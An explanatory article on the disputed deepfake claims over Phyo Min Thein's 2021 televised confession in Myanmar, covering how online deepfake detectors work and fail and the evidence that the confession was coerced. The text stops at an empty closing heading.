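# The disputed deepfake claims over Phyo Min Thein's televised confession, Myanmar 2021

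## What did the video show, and why did viewers doubt it?

On 23 March 2021, seven weeks after seizing power in Myanmar, the military showed a video of one of its prisoners, Phyo Min Thein. Until the coup, he had been chief minister of Yangon Region, which includes the country's largest city. In the video, he said he had taken US$600,000 and more than eleven kilograms of gold to the house of Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. Almost at once, people in Myanmar began to call the video a deepfake, meaning video or audio in which machine learning has altered or generated a person's face or voice. Specialists soon thought it more likely that the man was real and speaking under threat.

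### The coup and the chief minister

Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), won the general election of November 2020. The army alleged fraud. On 1 February 2021 it arrested the party's leaders and took power, promising a new election after a one-year state of emergency. It has always maintained that the takeover was constitutional because the government had refused to investigate the alleged fraud, as Frontier Myanmar reported in *As nine more die, military labels NLD ‘authoritarian’ and promises ‘genuine democracy’*. But the deposed president, Win Myint, testified in court that October that the military had tried to make him resign hours before the coup and had warned him that he could be seriously harmed if he refused, according to his lawyer, cited by Euronews (2021). The new military government, or junta, was called the State Administration Council.

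Phyo Min Thein was an odd witness for a military government to produce. Myanmar Now's *Former NLD chief minister testifies against Suu Kyi in corruption case* traces his career back to the 1988 uprising, which he joined as a university student. An earlier military government jailed him for his politics in 1991. It extended his seven-year sentence while he was serving it, and he did not get out until 2005. He joined the NLD and won a seat in parliament in 2012, then became chief minister of Yangon in 2016. People once spoke of him as Suu Kyi's possible successor. In 2019, when she went to The Hague to defend Myanmar against charges of genocide, he told a crowd in Yangon to stand with her.

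Phyo Min Thein drew criticism from business and from within his own party while in office, and he did not run in 2020. Soldiers still arrested him along with the other party leaders after the coup.

### The confession

On 11 March, twelve days before the video appeared, the junta's spokesman, Brigadier-General Zaw Min Tun, told a press conference that Phyo Min Thein had admitted giving Suu Kyi the money and the gold. He also accused the president and several other chief ministers of corruption. Frontier Myanmar thought the accusations together looked designed to keep the NLD's leaders out of politics permanently. Suu Kyi's lawyer, Khin Maung Zaw, called the allegation against her groundless and the part about dollars and gold bars "the most hilarious joke of all", according to The Daily Star's *Coup in Myanmar*. The junta had offered no evidence for it, BBC News noted in *Aung San Suu Kyi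 illegal payments claim 'ridiculous'*.

The video added detail. Eleven Media's *Myanmar's SAC airs confession video of former Yangon Chief Minister* (2021) has the fullest English text of it. Phyo Min Thein begins with the Daw Khin Kyi Foundation, a charity that Suu Kyi named after her mother. He says that people who wanted to win her favour donated to it, and that it rented land from the construction ministry for around 1.5 million kyat when an outsider would have paid 3.5 to 4 million.

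Then he comes to the visits. He speaks of going to Suu Kyi's house "around 3 or 4 times" but describes only three occasions:

- In December 2017 he brought silk, $200,000 in hundred-dollar bills and 25 pieces of gold weighing 2.5 viss. (The viss is a Burmese unit of about 1.6 kilograms.)
- At some point in 2018, in a month he does not name, he brought another $200,000 and another 2.5 viss.
- In June 2018 he brought $200,000 and 20 pieces of gold weighing 2 viss, together with a small Buddha image that a senior monk had asked him to deliver.

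The gifts total $600,000 and 7 viss (about 11.4 kilograms) of gold. The Daily Star valued the gold at $680,000, which would make the whole gift worth nearly $1.3 million. He says he wanted her "support and protection" for his work and his businesses in Yangon. She was free to spend the money on herself, the party or the foundation. He says he drew on his family's gold and diamond business and discussed the gifts with his wife beforehand.

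By Phyo Min Thein's account, nobody else saw the gifts change hands, because he left his driver and his secretary in the car each time. His dates also differed from those the spokesman gave on 11 March. According to Eleven Media, the spokesman placed all the payments between December 2017 and March 2018, but the last visit in the video was in June. *Myanmar's Daw Aung San Suu Kyi Says Ex-Minister's Bribe Claim 'Absurd'* (2021), published by The Irrawaddy that October, summarised the video but gave the spokesman's dates. The junta had already made the complaint about cheap land. Five days before the video, the state newspaper, the Global New Light of Myanmar (2021), carried a press release on the foundation's leases that put the loss to the state at 1.4 billion kyat a year. These details don't show whether the pictures were genuine, but they do suggest that the words followed the prosecution's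 case rather closely.

The source of this text, Eleven Media, was on bad terms with Phyo Min Thein. Early in his term, the company's head, Than Htut Aung, had accused him in print of accepting a $100,000 watch as a bribe. *The Yangon Chief Minister Explained about His Notorious Watch*, published in Myanmar Insider, covered the dispute and the press conference he called to explain himself. But other outlets reported the same silk, dollars and gold, and there is no sign that Eleven Media's text misrepresents what he said.

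Accounts differ on where the video was shown on 23 March. KrASIA, in *Did Myanmar’s military deepfake a minister’s corruption confession?*, placed it on Myawaddy TV, the army's own channel. Coconuts, in *Is this guy for real?*, named MRTV, the state broadcaster. Eleven Media and Outlook India described a press conference, which Outlook India located in the capital, Naypyitaw, and The Financial Express, in *Myanmar army airs on TV allegations of bribery against Suu Kyi* (2021), carried a Reuters report of a "televised news conference". Most likely all of them were right, and the junta played the video to reporters at an event that more than one channel carried. Two days later the Global New Light of Myanmar announced a similar arrangement for the Armed Forces Day parade, which MRTV, Myawaddy and a third channel would all show live. No source confirms that channels shared coverage of the video,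 so it remains uncertain which of them showed it, though the press conference is well established.

On the same programme, the junta also showed a mayor of Naypyitaw alleging that the NLD had invented voters, and it replayed a video of a construction magnate, Maung Weik, who said he had paid Suu Kyi $550,000. Myawaddy had first aired the Maung Weik video the week before, as Frontier Myanmar reported in *Aung San Suu Kyi to face new corruption charges*, so by 23 March viewers were already familiar with this kind of video.

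### Why people thought it was fake

People who had met Phyo Min Thein focused on the voice. The historian Thant Myint-U, who had met him dozens of times, wrote on Twitter that "this doesn't sound like his voice at all". Naung Kham, an editorial assistant at the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia who had interviewed him, tweeted that the voice was different from the one he remembered. This is the most interesting of the doubts because, unlike the lip movements, the voice could be judged only by people who knew him. It is also hard to weigh, because Naung Kham was comparing the video with a memory, and a frightened man reading a text aloud in a bare room may not sound much like himself.

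Viewers commented most on the lips, which seemed out of sync with the sound. Six months later, The Irrawaddy still gave this as the reason the public had not believed the video. But sound and picture can fall out of sync for mundane reasons too, and many people were watching copies. KrASIA, for instance, used a still from an upload by Voice of Myanmar, a local outlet. Sam Gregory, programme director of WITNESS, a human rights group specialising in video, told KrASIA that the speaker sometimes appeared completely out of sync in the lower-resolution versions. If the mismatch was worse in the poorer copies, some of it presumably came from the copying.

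Viewers also found the way he sat suspicious. Coconuts described him as "stone-faced" and far from natural. One Twitter user, @Khant_htoon, complained that "his movement is repeating". Repetition would be a telling sign of forgery, because a forger with only a few seconds of usable footage might loop it. The user did not identify a particular gesture or moment, though, and a person reading from cards under stress will also hold still and repeat the same small movements. Others cited the visual noise on the screen as evidence of editing.

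Distrust of the people who had released the video underlay all these observations. The junta wanted Suu Kyi discredited and convicted, and Outlook India reported that most people dismissed the bribery story as an attempt to frame her. The military's recent record also hurt its credibility. Earlier that month, state newspapers and pro-military accounts had claimed that a third party, not the security forces, was killing protesters, a campaign described in Frontier Myanmar's *Disinformation campaign tries* (2021). By the day of the video, the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a monitoring group, had verified 261 protesters' deaths. Worry about official disinformation also predated the coup. At a WITNESS (2020) meeting on deepfakes, participants from the region named Myanmar among the conflict areas where they feared that a state would spread falsehoods to set off mob violence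 and to disguise its own violence.

All this gave viewers very good reason to doubt the accusation, but much weaker reason to think a computer had made the video, since a government with a motive to fake a confession has the same motive to force one.

### Three ways to fake it

People who called the video fake meant different things by it, and often did not say which. They could have meant at least three things, and each fits the video's oddities differently.

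A **face swap** is a deepfake that puts one person's face on another person's body. KrASIA found that many viewers in Myanmar and elsewhere in Southeast Asia were convinced that somebody else had sat in the chair and read the text, and that software had given him Phyo Min Thein's features. This would explain the voice, which would be the impostor's. But the body, hands and posture would also be the impostor's. Phyo Min Thein's acquaintances might have been expected to notice that, but their published complaints were about how he sounded.

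A **lip-sync deepfake** starts with real footage of the right person and alters only the mouth and lower face to match a different soundtrack. Gregory thought this was the more likely of the two kinds of deepfake that people were worried about. It would also explain an unfamiliar voice, and perhaps some strangeness around the mouth. But badly matched lips are awkward evidence for this kind of deepfake, because the technique is designed to make the lips match the sound.

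The third and simplest possibility is that someone laid another man's voice over real footage of Phyo Min Thein and left the picture unaltered. Gregory raised this possibility because the sound and picture were so far out of sync in some of the lower-resolution copies. Dubbing would explain both why the voice sounded wrong and why the lips did not match it, and any television studio has been able to do it for decades. A dubbed video is not a deepfake unless software generated the voice, and a program that searches for altered faces would not detect this kind of dubbing.

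People arguing online mixed these ideas together. Coconuts reported the labels "poorly edited", "deepfake" and "forged", and the tweet about repeating movement blamed both lip-syncing and bad editing. The differences hardly mattered to most of the people sharing the video, whose point was that the junta was lying.

### How the claim spread

The deepfake claim spread on Twitter and Facebook and reached the regional press within a day or so. It looked like a finding because some viewers had run the video through free online tools, including Deepware and Sensity. Deepware put the chance of a deepfake at about 90 per cent, and people shared that figure widely because it was much easier to pass along than an argument about lip movements. WITNESS (2021) later described these testers as amateur sleuths and online commentators who did not know how such tools work or when they fail, and who had no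 expert to ask for a second opinion.

Jokes also appeared quickly. One Facebook user put Phyo Min Thein's face into Wombo, an app that animates a photograph so that the person in it appears to sing, and posted a clip of the detained chief minister bobbing along to a song. So at least one undoubted deepfake of him, not made by the military, was circulating that week.

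## Why did an online detector call it a deepfake?

The 90 per cent score that KrASIA reported came from Deepware's scanner, a deepfake detector that scores how likely a video is to contain AI manipulation. Tech Monitor, in a later article on the detection industry, gave 98 per cent for the same scanner and reported that Sensity's tool had not judged the video a deepfake. Neither article identifies which copy of the video was scanned, so the difference in scores may come from a different upload, a different version of the software, or both. The disagreement between Deepware and Sensity matters more, and people shared the result that called the video a deepfake.

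Specialists thought the footage was probably genuine. If they were right, Deepware's score was a false positive, meaning the detector flagged unmanipulated footage as fake. Nobody has published a diagnosis of this scan, so any explanation has to rest on how the scanner works and how similar detectors fail.

### How the scanner works

Deepware's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as the page stood in January 2026, outlines the method. That is nearly five years after the scan, but the outline fits an account of the model from 2022 by Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2022), in *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service*, who had built a similar service of their own. The scanner works roughly like this:

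1. It takes about one frame from each second of video, which Deepware found a good compromise between speed and accuracy.
2. It finds the faces in those frames and groups the ones that seem to belong to the same person.
3. It drops any face that does not recur, since a stray "face" is often a patch of background.
4. A neural network gives each remaining face a score.
5. The scanner combines the scores into one percentage for the video.

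Deepware does not explain the last step. The MeVer service averages the scores for each person in each shot and then reports the highest average, so one bad shot can decide the result. Deepware's scanner can also run several networks and combine their outputs, according to the notes that accompany its code.

The network is an EfficientNet-B7, a standard image classifier. Deepware took a version already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs and trained it further on real and fake faces. It classifies each frame separately, but a longer video does not make the result much more reliable. Five minutes of footage would yield about 300 faces, all showing the same man in the same light after the same compression, so an error on one would probably recur on others.

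Because the scanner judges still frames, it also never compares the lips with the sound. Deepware's page states that the scanner does not check the voice either. The scan therefore could not test the complaints about poor synchronisation, or the strongest ground for suspicion, which was that people who knew Phyo Min Thein did not recognise his voice.

Even a lip-sync deepfake lay at the edge of what the scanner could test. Deepware describes its target as face swaps. The MeVer service, which learned mostly from the same data, got 78 and 86 per cent on two kinds of face swap, but only 58 and 59 per cent on two methods that change a person's expression and leave the identity alone. Guessing would get 50. (These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real videos passed.)

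### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Deepware's training data came from a competition that Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) says that the company filmed 3,426 paid actors and used 960 of them to make the clips. The training set held 119,154 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. Facebook made most of the fakes with the kind of face-swapping software that hobbyists used. It also put other people's voices on some clips, but the competition did not count a changed voice as a deepfake, so a clip with a genuine face and another person's voice, as a dubbed confession would be, counted as real.

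More than 2,000 teams entered. Facebook ranked their detectors on 10,000 unseen clips, half of them fake. Half the clips came from the internet and the rest from the filmed actors. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's technology chief, told Engadget that the winning models were 82 per cent accurate, but Tech Monitor gives the best result on unseen videos as 65.18 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

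The winner, Selim Seferbekov, also used an EfficientNet-B7, which makes his results a fair guide to what Deepware's scanner could do. The competition scored entries by log loss, which grades the probability a detector gives and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every clip a 50 per cent chance of being fake scores about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the clips of actors but 0.66 on the clips from the internet, so on ordinary internet video its probabilities were hardly more informative than giving 50 per cent every time.

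Deepware had also entered, and in *Deepfake Safari is On* it celebrated ranking first among 133 teams on the opening day, with a score of 0.69297. That is almost exactly the coin-toss score, but a first-day result is weak evidence about the scanner that viewers used in 2021. Baxevanakis and colleagues later tested Deepware's public model on three other collections and found a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent, 78 per cent and, for deepfakes gathered from video-sharing sites, 67 per cent.

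Deepware's model was better at ranking videos than at classifying them as real or fake. Researchers measure ranking with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real video. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the deepfakes from video-sharing sites, Deepware's AUC was 0.86. It often scored the fakes above the real videos, but the 50 per cent cutoff did not separate the two groups well.

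*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), which appeared in the same month as the broadcast, tested leading detectors on deepfakes that internet users had made and shared. It attributed the detectors' poor performance to differences between those videos and the ones in the training sets.

### Why a poor copy might look fake

Deepware recommends video of at least 1920 by 1080 pixels. Viewers were using uploads and re-uploads of a television broadcast. Sam Gregory of WITNESS warned in KrASIA that the case was too important to settle with detector scores alone, particularly scores from low-resolution, compressed copies.

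Compression saves space by discarding fine detail, most of which viewers won't miss. Each time someone uploads a video to another platform, the platform usually compresses it again, and the losses add up to blur, blockiness and jerky motion, known as compression artefacts. A face swap leaves some similar marks. Most of the swapped faces in Facebook's training clips started as images only 128 or 256 pixels across, which the software fitted into a much sharper frame and smoothed around the edges. A network trained on such clips can easily learn to treat softness as a sign of forgery, even when compression has softened a genuine face.

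The training clips would have done little to correct this. The actors' footage was mostly high-definition, and Facebook added blur, noise and lower-quality encoding to the test clips but not to the training clips. Competitors could themselves degrade the training clips, and many probably did, but it is unknown whether Deepware did.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. CERTH-ITI's *Model Card* (2022), the user guide to the MeVer service, warns that blurry or low-quality faces can cause false positives. *SynthForensics* (2026), a test of 15 newer detectors, found that the best relied on fine traces that compression gradually destroys, while the weakest relied on coarser cues, some of which compression itself may have introduced.

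But compression may also lead a detector to pass a fake as real. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) notes that heavy compression wipes out the fine residue that many detectors need. One test of Deepware fits that pattern better, though its twenty videos are too few to settle much. *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* ran ten known deepfakes and ten genuine viral videos through Deepware and a university platform. One of the two, apparently Deepware, caught only a minority of the fakes. The study reports few false alarms overall in this sample, although its summary also mentions frequent false positives.

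A poor copy is still the most likely cause of Deepware's verdict. A better test would be to scan genuine footage of Phyo Min Thein from before the coup, compressed to match the copies in circulation. If that footage also scored 90 per cent, it would almost confirm that poor picture quality caused the verdict. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The poor picture doesn't count in the junta's favour, since Gregory suggested that Myawaddy could have lowered the quality on purpose to hide a forgery.

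### What 90 per cent means

The chance that a video is fake depends partly on how common fakes are among videos of the same kind, so even a good detector's score does not give that chance by itself. Many people nevertheless read the confession's score as a 90 per cent chance that the video was fake.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 comparable videos are fake and 950 are real. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the real videos. It therefore flags 45 fakes and 95 real videos, so a flagged video has a 45 in 140 chance of being fake, or about 32 per cent. If poor copies raise the rate of false alarms to 30 per cent, the detector flags 285 real videos along with the same 45 fakes, and the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

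The chance that a flagged video is fake is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of videos that are fake, *s* is the share of fakes the detector flags and *f* is the share of real videos it wrongly flags. The table keeps *s* at 90 per cent and varies *p* and *f*. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Share of comparable videos that are fake | Chance that a flagged video is fake, if the detector flags 10% of real videos | The same, if it flags 30% |
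|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 3% |
| 5% | 32% | 14% |
| 20% | 69% | 43% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% |

A score of 90 per cent is stronger evidence than a bare flag, which a score of 51 would also produce, but it helps less than one might expect. Baxevanakis and colleagues report that Deepware trained its network on equal numbers of real and fake videos. If the scores were perfectly accurate for such a mixture, a score of 90 would mean a 90 per cent chance that a video was fake only where half of all videos are fake. Where 5 per cent are fake, it would again mean a 32 per cent chance, and Tech Monitor's 98 would mean about 72 per cent. The results from Facebook's competition give little reason to think that the scores were that accurate on internet video.

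The disagreement is over what share of scanned videos are deepfakes. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one in a million videos in ordinary online traffic might be deepfakes, in which case even an excellent detector would raise more false alarms than it caught fakes. But people scan videos that already look suspicious. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected videos that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Of the 2,036 they could label, 964 were fake.

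Nobody knows what share of televised confessions under military rule in 2021 were forged. A viewer who already thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the junta had forged the video could reasonably become 90 per cent confident after a detector with few false alarms flagged it, but much of that confidence would have come from the viewer's opinion of the junta.

### How good are detectors now?

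Detectors have improved since 2021, mostly on material that resembles their training data. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) presented GenD, a detector that beat more complicated ones on average across 14 collections of deepfakes. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), models by Richings, Leblanc and colleagues reached an AUC above 0.998 on current fakes, but the share of fakes they caught fell by over 30 per cent when the fakes were made with techniques from six months later.

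Detectors do much worse on videos from real life. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested three freely available video detectors that had reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on their original tests, and they scored only 0.50 to 0.63. Retraining on part of the new collection raised the best of them to 0.82. The best commercial video detector was 78 per cent accurate. Sensity took part, but the results are anonymous, so its score is unknown. Chandra and colleagues estimated that human analysts who trace a video's source and examine it closely get at least 90 per cent right. A common mistake among the analysts was to confuse dubbed videos with lip-synced ones, which resembles the confusion in Myanmar.

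*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political videos from social media, including genuine ones that people had wrongly called deepfakes. Three commercial video tools had AUCs of 0.45, 0.59 and 0.78. About 82 per cent of the videos were fake, so labelling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three tools. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, ranked the videos better, with an AUC of 0.85. Lin and colleagues suggest that such models may benefit from looking up current information online, which is closer to what a human fact-checker does.

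Compression is still a serious weakness for detectors. In *SynthForensics*, heavy compression cut the average AUC from 0.68 to 0.45 on one collection, but only from 0.69 to 0.61 on another. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated a video's full path through social media. When set to flag 5 per cent of real videos as fake, seven detectors caught an average of 2.8 per cent of the fakes, which is worse than chance.

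The latest test, from November 2026, is the closest to the conditions in Myanmar, though its fakes come from newer video generators and are not mainly face swaps. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) compressed 10,000 videos up to 20 times each to imitate repeated sharing across platforms. None of the 18 detectors caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes when limited to wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the real videos. One detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5, equivalent to random guessing, within five rounds of compression. GenD scored an AUC of 0.57 on the whole collection.

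The detectors also disagreed widely when run at their makers' own settings. One flagged every real video as fake, while another passed 99.9 per cent of them. Differences in settings alone could explain why Deepware and Sensity disagreed about the confession. People did no better than the detectors. When 225 volunteers, 13 of them AI specialists, judged a sample of the clips, they were right 55 per cent of the time and mistook about a third of the real clips for fakes.

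The clearest progress since 2021 is in detecting lip-syncing and synthetic voices, which Deepware's scanner could not do. DeepFake-o-meter, a free platform from the University at Buffalo that runs many detectors side by side, added one for lip-syncing in November 2025, though it warns users that its results may be inaccurate or inconsistent. The best commercial voice detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* was 89 per cent accurate, but that figure is probably too high because Chandra and colleagues used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Retrained open models were about seven points less accurate on speech in languages other than English. A doubter could now at least test Phyo Min Thein's voice, but the result would need a lot of caution because the recording is compressed and in Burmese.

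## Was it faked, or was it coerced?

Even a perfect deepfake detector could have shown only whether software had altered the footage. People also disagreed about whether Phyo Min Thein spoke freely and whether he had really paid Suu Kyi, and they often treated an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. But the junta could have filmed him, without altering the footage, reading a false story under threat or being forced to admit something he had done. In principle, it could also have forged a video of a true confession, though it is hard to see why it would have.

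The word "deepfake" appealed to people partly because it seemed to discredit both the video and the confession. If the man on the screen was not really speaking, he had confessed to nothing. A coerced confession is one that a detainee really makes, but under threat or pressure. This explanation is messier because the video would be real, but there would still be no reason to believe what he said in it.

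### Gregory's reading of the footage

Coconuts reported that "experts" doubted the deepfake theory, but Sam Gregory of WITNESS is the only one that Coconuts or KrASIA named. He blamed compression for the small glitches in the picture and thought it might also explain the unnatural lips. To explain the voice, he pointed to how the junta had recorded it. Phyo Min Thein was "speaking under duress, from a teleprompter and in a bare room", Gregory told KrASIA, whereas the people who knew his voice had in mind something more like a television interview. Fear can flatten a voice, reading aloud removes the pauses and emphases that friends recognise, and bare walls add echo.

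Gregory's explanation is somewhat circular, because duress can explain why Phyo Min Thein sounded unlike himself only if he was the one speaking, which was the point in dispute. The teleprompter was also an inference. The explanation shows that a genuine recording could have sounded wrong, but it doesn't establish that this one was genuine.

His practical argument was stronger. The military had held Phyo Min Thein since the coup and could easily have forced him to read a text on camera. A convincing deepfake would have required skills that, as Coconuts noted, were still far from widespread. Gregory concluded that the words were probably not the minister's own, but that it was "unlikely they are being placed there digitally". The relative ease of coercion doesn't rule out a deepfake, but the argument is still strong here because coercion was available and would have served the junta just as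 well.

Gregory also expressed doubts at the time. He thought the copies were too poor for a firm analysis. His suggestion that the channel had degraded the picture on purpose is hard to test, because a bad picture would then fit either explanation. One check would be to compare the best surviving recording of the broadcast with the worst copies. If the mouth looked normal in the best recording, compression probably caused the distortion, but those who doubted the video would have a stronger case if the distortion was already there.

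The voice was the more serious problem. Gregory called it "challenging" and said it would benefit from further analysis, because compression of the picture does not explain why acquaintances did not recognise the voice. Even convincing evidence that nobody had altered his face would have left open whether he spoke the words on the soundtrack, since genuine footage can be dubbed.

### From "more likely" to a flat statement

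The day after the broadcast, Gregory told Coconuts that "we increasingly think" a forced confession was the more likely explanation. By 14 July, Gregory (2021) was slightly firmer, writing in *Pre-Empting a Crisis*, a post on WITNESS's blog, "It probably wasn't a deepfake". MediaCommons' *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, published later, calls the video "a forced confession not a digitally falsified forgery", without qualification, and describes the detectors' verdict as erroneous.

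The note's author and exact date are unconfirmed. It discusses a video that Georgia's former president, Mikheil Saakashvili, released on the eve of elections in the autumn of 2021, so the note must be later than the July post. It also cites a 2021 article by Gregory.

The stronger wording does not seem to rest on new technical work. Between March and the note, nobody appears to have published a forensic study of the picture or an expert comparison of the voice with older recordings. The two academic articles that MediaCommons cites concern journalism about deepfakes and ways of establishing authenticity in general. Phyo Min Thein's appearance in court, an important piece of new evidence, may have come before the note, but the note does not mention it. The note is about how the public investigates videos, and it uses Myanmar as an example. The flat statement is probably right, but anyone who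 cites it as a forensic finding is relying on a judgement that Gregory first made from poor copies within a day of the broadcast.

### Phyo Min Thein in court

Suu Kyi's trial on four of the corruption charges opened in Naypyitaw on 1 October 2021, and the prosecution called Phyo Min Thein as a main witness on one of them. Her lead lawyer, Khin Maung Zaw, told Myanmar Now that he "testified the same thing as in the video". The lawyer said Phyo Min Thein kept his head down, did not look Suu Kyi in the face and spoke so softly that the defence had to ask him to speak up. Phyo Min Thein told the court that he had a chronic heart condition and had caught coronavirus twice in recent months, and that someone else had arranged his trip to the capital.

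The judge wanted the defence to question him that day, to spare him a second trip from Yangon. Her lawyers refused. They had seen the case files only just before the hearing, and Suu Kyi had not yet consulted with them about the cases. He therefore came back on 8 October, and another of her lawyers, Kyi Win, described the cross-examination in an interview with The Irrawaddy. Phyo Min Thein made four admissions that matter here:

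- He had been in an interrogation camp for nearly nine months. (Since the coup was a little over eight months old, either he or the lawyer was rounding up.)
- The junta had not charged him, although it had charged the president and other senior members of the party.
- He did not remember the dates on which he gave Suu Kyi the gold and the dollars.
- He knew that nobody had found the gold or the dollars in her possession or submitted them to the court.

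He again spoke in a low voice and looked at nobody. Kyi Win added that he answered only "Yes" or "No", so some of the admissions may be the lawyers' words that he merely agreed to.

All of this comes from the defence. The court sat behind closed doors, and the junta barred Suu Kyi's lawyers from speaking publicly that same October, according to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The lawyers had an interest in presenting Phyo Min Thein as a cowed and unreliable witness, which may have affected how they described his manner. But his repeating the accusation, the part of their account most relevant to the deepfake claim, is the part they were least likely to invent, because it could only hurt their client. Still, "the same thing" is a lawyer's summary, and without a public transcript nobody outside the court can compare the details.

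Phyo Min Thein gave at least rough dates for his visits in the video, but in October he could not say when he had paid. Eleven Media's text of the video puts the visits between December 2017 and June 2018, while an article in The Irrawaddy puts them between December 2017 and March 2018. His failure to remember in October is consistent with his having read someone else's text in March and no longer having it in front of him. But Kyi Win did not make clear whether Phyo Min Thein had forgotten the months or only the days, and an honest witness could forget either after three years. Saying he did not remember was also the safest answer if he feared contradicting himself.

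He may also have added a detail about the money. In court he said the gold came from the reserves of his family's shop and the dollars from some businessmen, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Fmr. Yangon Chief minister Phyo Min Thein yet to be charged* (2021). In the video he had spoken of drawing on the family's gold and diamond business. The two versions are compatible, but the businessmen would have been worth tracing, and according to the article, nobody had investigated how he could afford such gifts.

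### How much the testimony proves

After October, doubters could no longer believe that Phyo Min Thein had never accused Suu Kyi of anything. If they still thought the junta had invented the whole speech, they also had to believe that it had later persuaded or forced him to adopt the speech as his own.

That is conceivable, because he had been in custody for seven weeks when the video appeared and for eight months when he testified, and a prisoner who refuses at first may later give in. A junta in a hurry to discredit Suu Kyi might not have wanted to wait. But forging a confession would have been a considerable risk, because he could have disowned it, especially once defence lawyers questioned him. The simpler explanation is that the military already had his cooperation, however it got it, when its spokesman announced his admission on 11 March.

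Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to see how far the testimony should move someone:

*odds after the testimony = odds before × (chance of such testimony if the video was real ÷ chance of it if the video was forged)*

The harder it would have been to obtain Phyo Min Thein's October testimony after a forgery, the more strongly it suggests that the recording was real. Suppose a viewer first thought a real recording three times as likely as a forgery, a probability of 75 per cent. For illustration only, let the chance of matching testimony be 80 per cent if he had really made the statement in March, and 40 per cent if the junta had forged it and had to win him over afterwards. The testimony would then double the odds to six to one, or about 86 per cent. If the junta could get any prisoner to say anything by October, the two chances would be equal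 and the testimony would not change the odds.

Even then, it supports the claim that he made the accusation but does not authenticate the video that viewers saw. The military might have filmed him and dubbed the audio because it disliked the sound, or it might have altered a sentence. The lawyers' accounts do not mention anyone showing him the video in court and asking whether he had made it, which would have been the most direct test available.

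His soft voice in court is at most weak evidence for Gregory's idea that a frightened man might not sound like the politician people remembered. The lawyers described its volume, and none of them compared it with the voice on television. By then he had also had coronavirus twice and spent several more months in detention.

### Did he speak freely?

The circumstances point strongly to pressure. The military kept Phyo Min Thein in an interrogation centre for eight months without charging him, while Eleven Myanmar counted seven other regional chief ministers among those facing corruption charges. Myanmar's anti-corruption law punishes both giving and taking bribes. When Lei Lei Maw, an earlier chief minister of Tanintharyi Region, was imprisoned for corruption, the company officials who had bribed her went to prison too. Phyo Min Thein had confessed on national television to handing over gold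 and cash worth more than a million dollars, but no charge followed. Kyi Win argued that such a man was not "an independent and credible witness".

The lawyer slightly overstated the contrast when he said that the junta had charged every other chief minister. The article lists three whose legal position was unclear, two reportedly under house arrest and one reportedly in India. In June, the junta's spokesman, Zaw Min Tun, had told the same outlet that investigations of all the former chief ministers were continuing and that no one was above the law. The outlet had a grievance against Phyo Min Thein, whose government had arrested three of its journalists in 2018, but he himself confirmed under cross-examination that he remained uncharged.

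Leniency of this kind could follow a bargain as easily as a threat, but a man in an interrogation camp is under pressure when his captors offer him a way out, even if nobody lays a hand on him. What happened to Phyo Min Thein there is not publicly known. One of Suu Kyi's lawyers told The Irrawaddy that she thought the junta had probably forced him, but she was in detention herself and was presumably judging from the circumstances. Tun Kyi, a former political prisoner, told Radio Free Asia that Phyo Min Thein should not have turned on her "no matter how much you have been tortured", which is a moral judgement rather than evidence that anyone tortured him.

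Thein Oo was more careful, although he had strong political reasons to dismiss the testimony. He was justice minister in the National Unity Government, the underground administration that opponents of the coup had set up. He told Myanmar Now that he could not say what pressure Phyo Min Thein was under, and that it was important to know whether he could testify "freely and independently". He added that the junta would torture and threaten some people into giving false testimony, but he did not claim to know that it had done so in this case.

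### Was the accusation true?

Suu Kyi denied it completely. She said that she had taken nothing from Phyo Min Thein, and she dismissed his testimony as "all absurd".

The best argument Suu Kyi's lawyers had was that the case contained almost no evidence besides Phyo Min Thein's word. Kyi Win told The Irrawaddy that nobody had complained of corruption by Suu Kyi before the coup, and that the authorities filed the case only after they had detained Phyo Min Thein. The prosecutor from the Anti-Corruption Commission, Ye Htet, read out notes of what other people had said, and the defence objected that this was hearsay. Kyi Win said that in an ordinary bribery case the commission would produce a bank account, a house or a car. The absence of the gold and banknotes doesn't prove her innocence, since they are easier to hide than a house, but it means that no independent evidence supported a statement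 made in military custody.

The defence also argued that Suu Kyi had no favours to sell. Under the 2008 constitution the president appoints chief ministers, who answer to him, and her post of State Counsellor gave her no authority over them. This was relevant to the legal charge, which required an abuse of position, but it is less convincing as an account of how power worked. She led the governing party, and Myanmar Now describes her as the person who made Phyo Min Thein chief minister, so someone in his position could well have thought her goodwill worth paying for.

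Confessions are usually believed because people seldom incriminate themselves without cause. Coercion removes that reason for belief, though a coerced statement can still be true. Phyo Min Thein had an obvious reason to confess whether or not the accusation was true, so it needed outside support, which the prosecution does not appear to have had.

### The verdict and its aftermath

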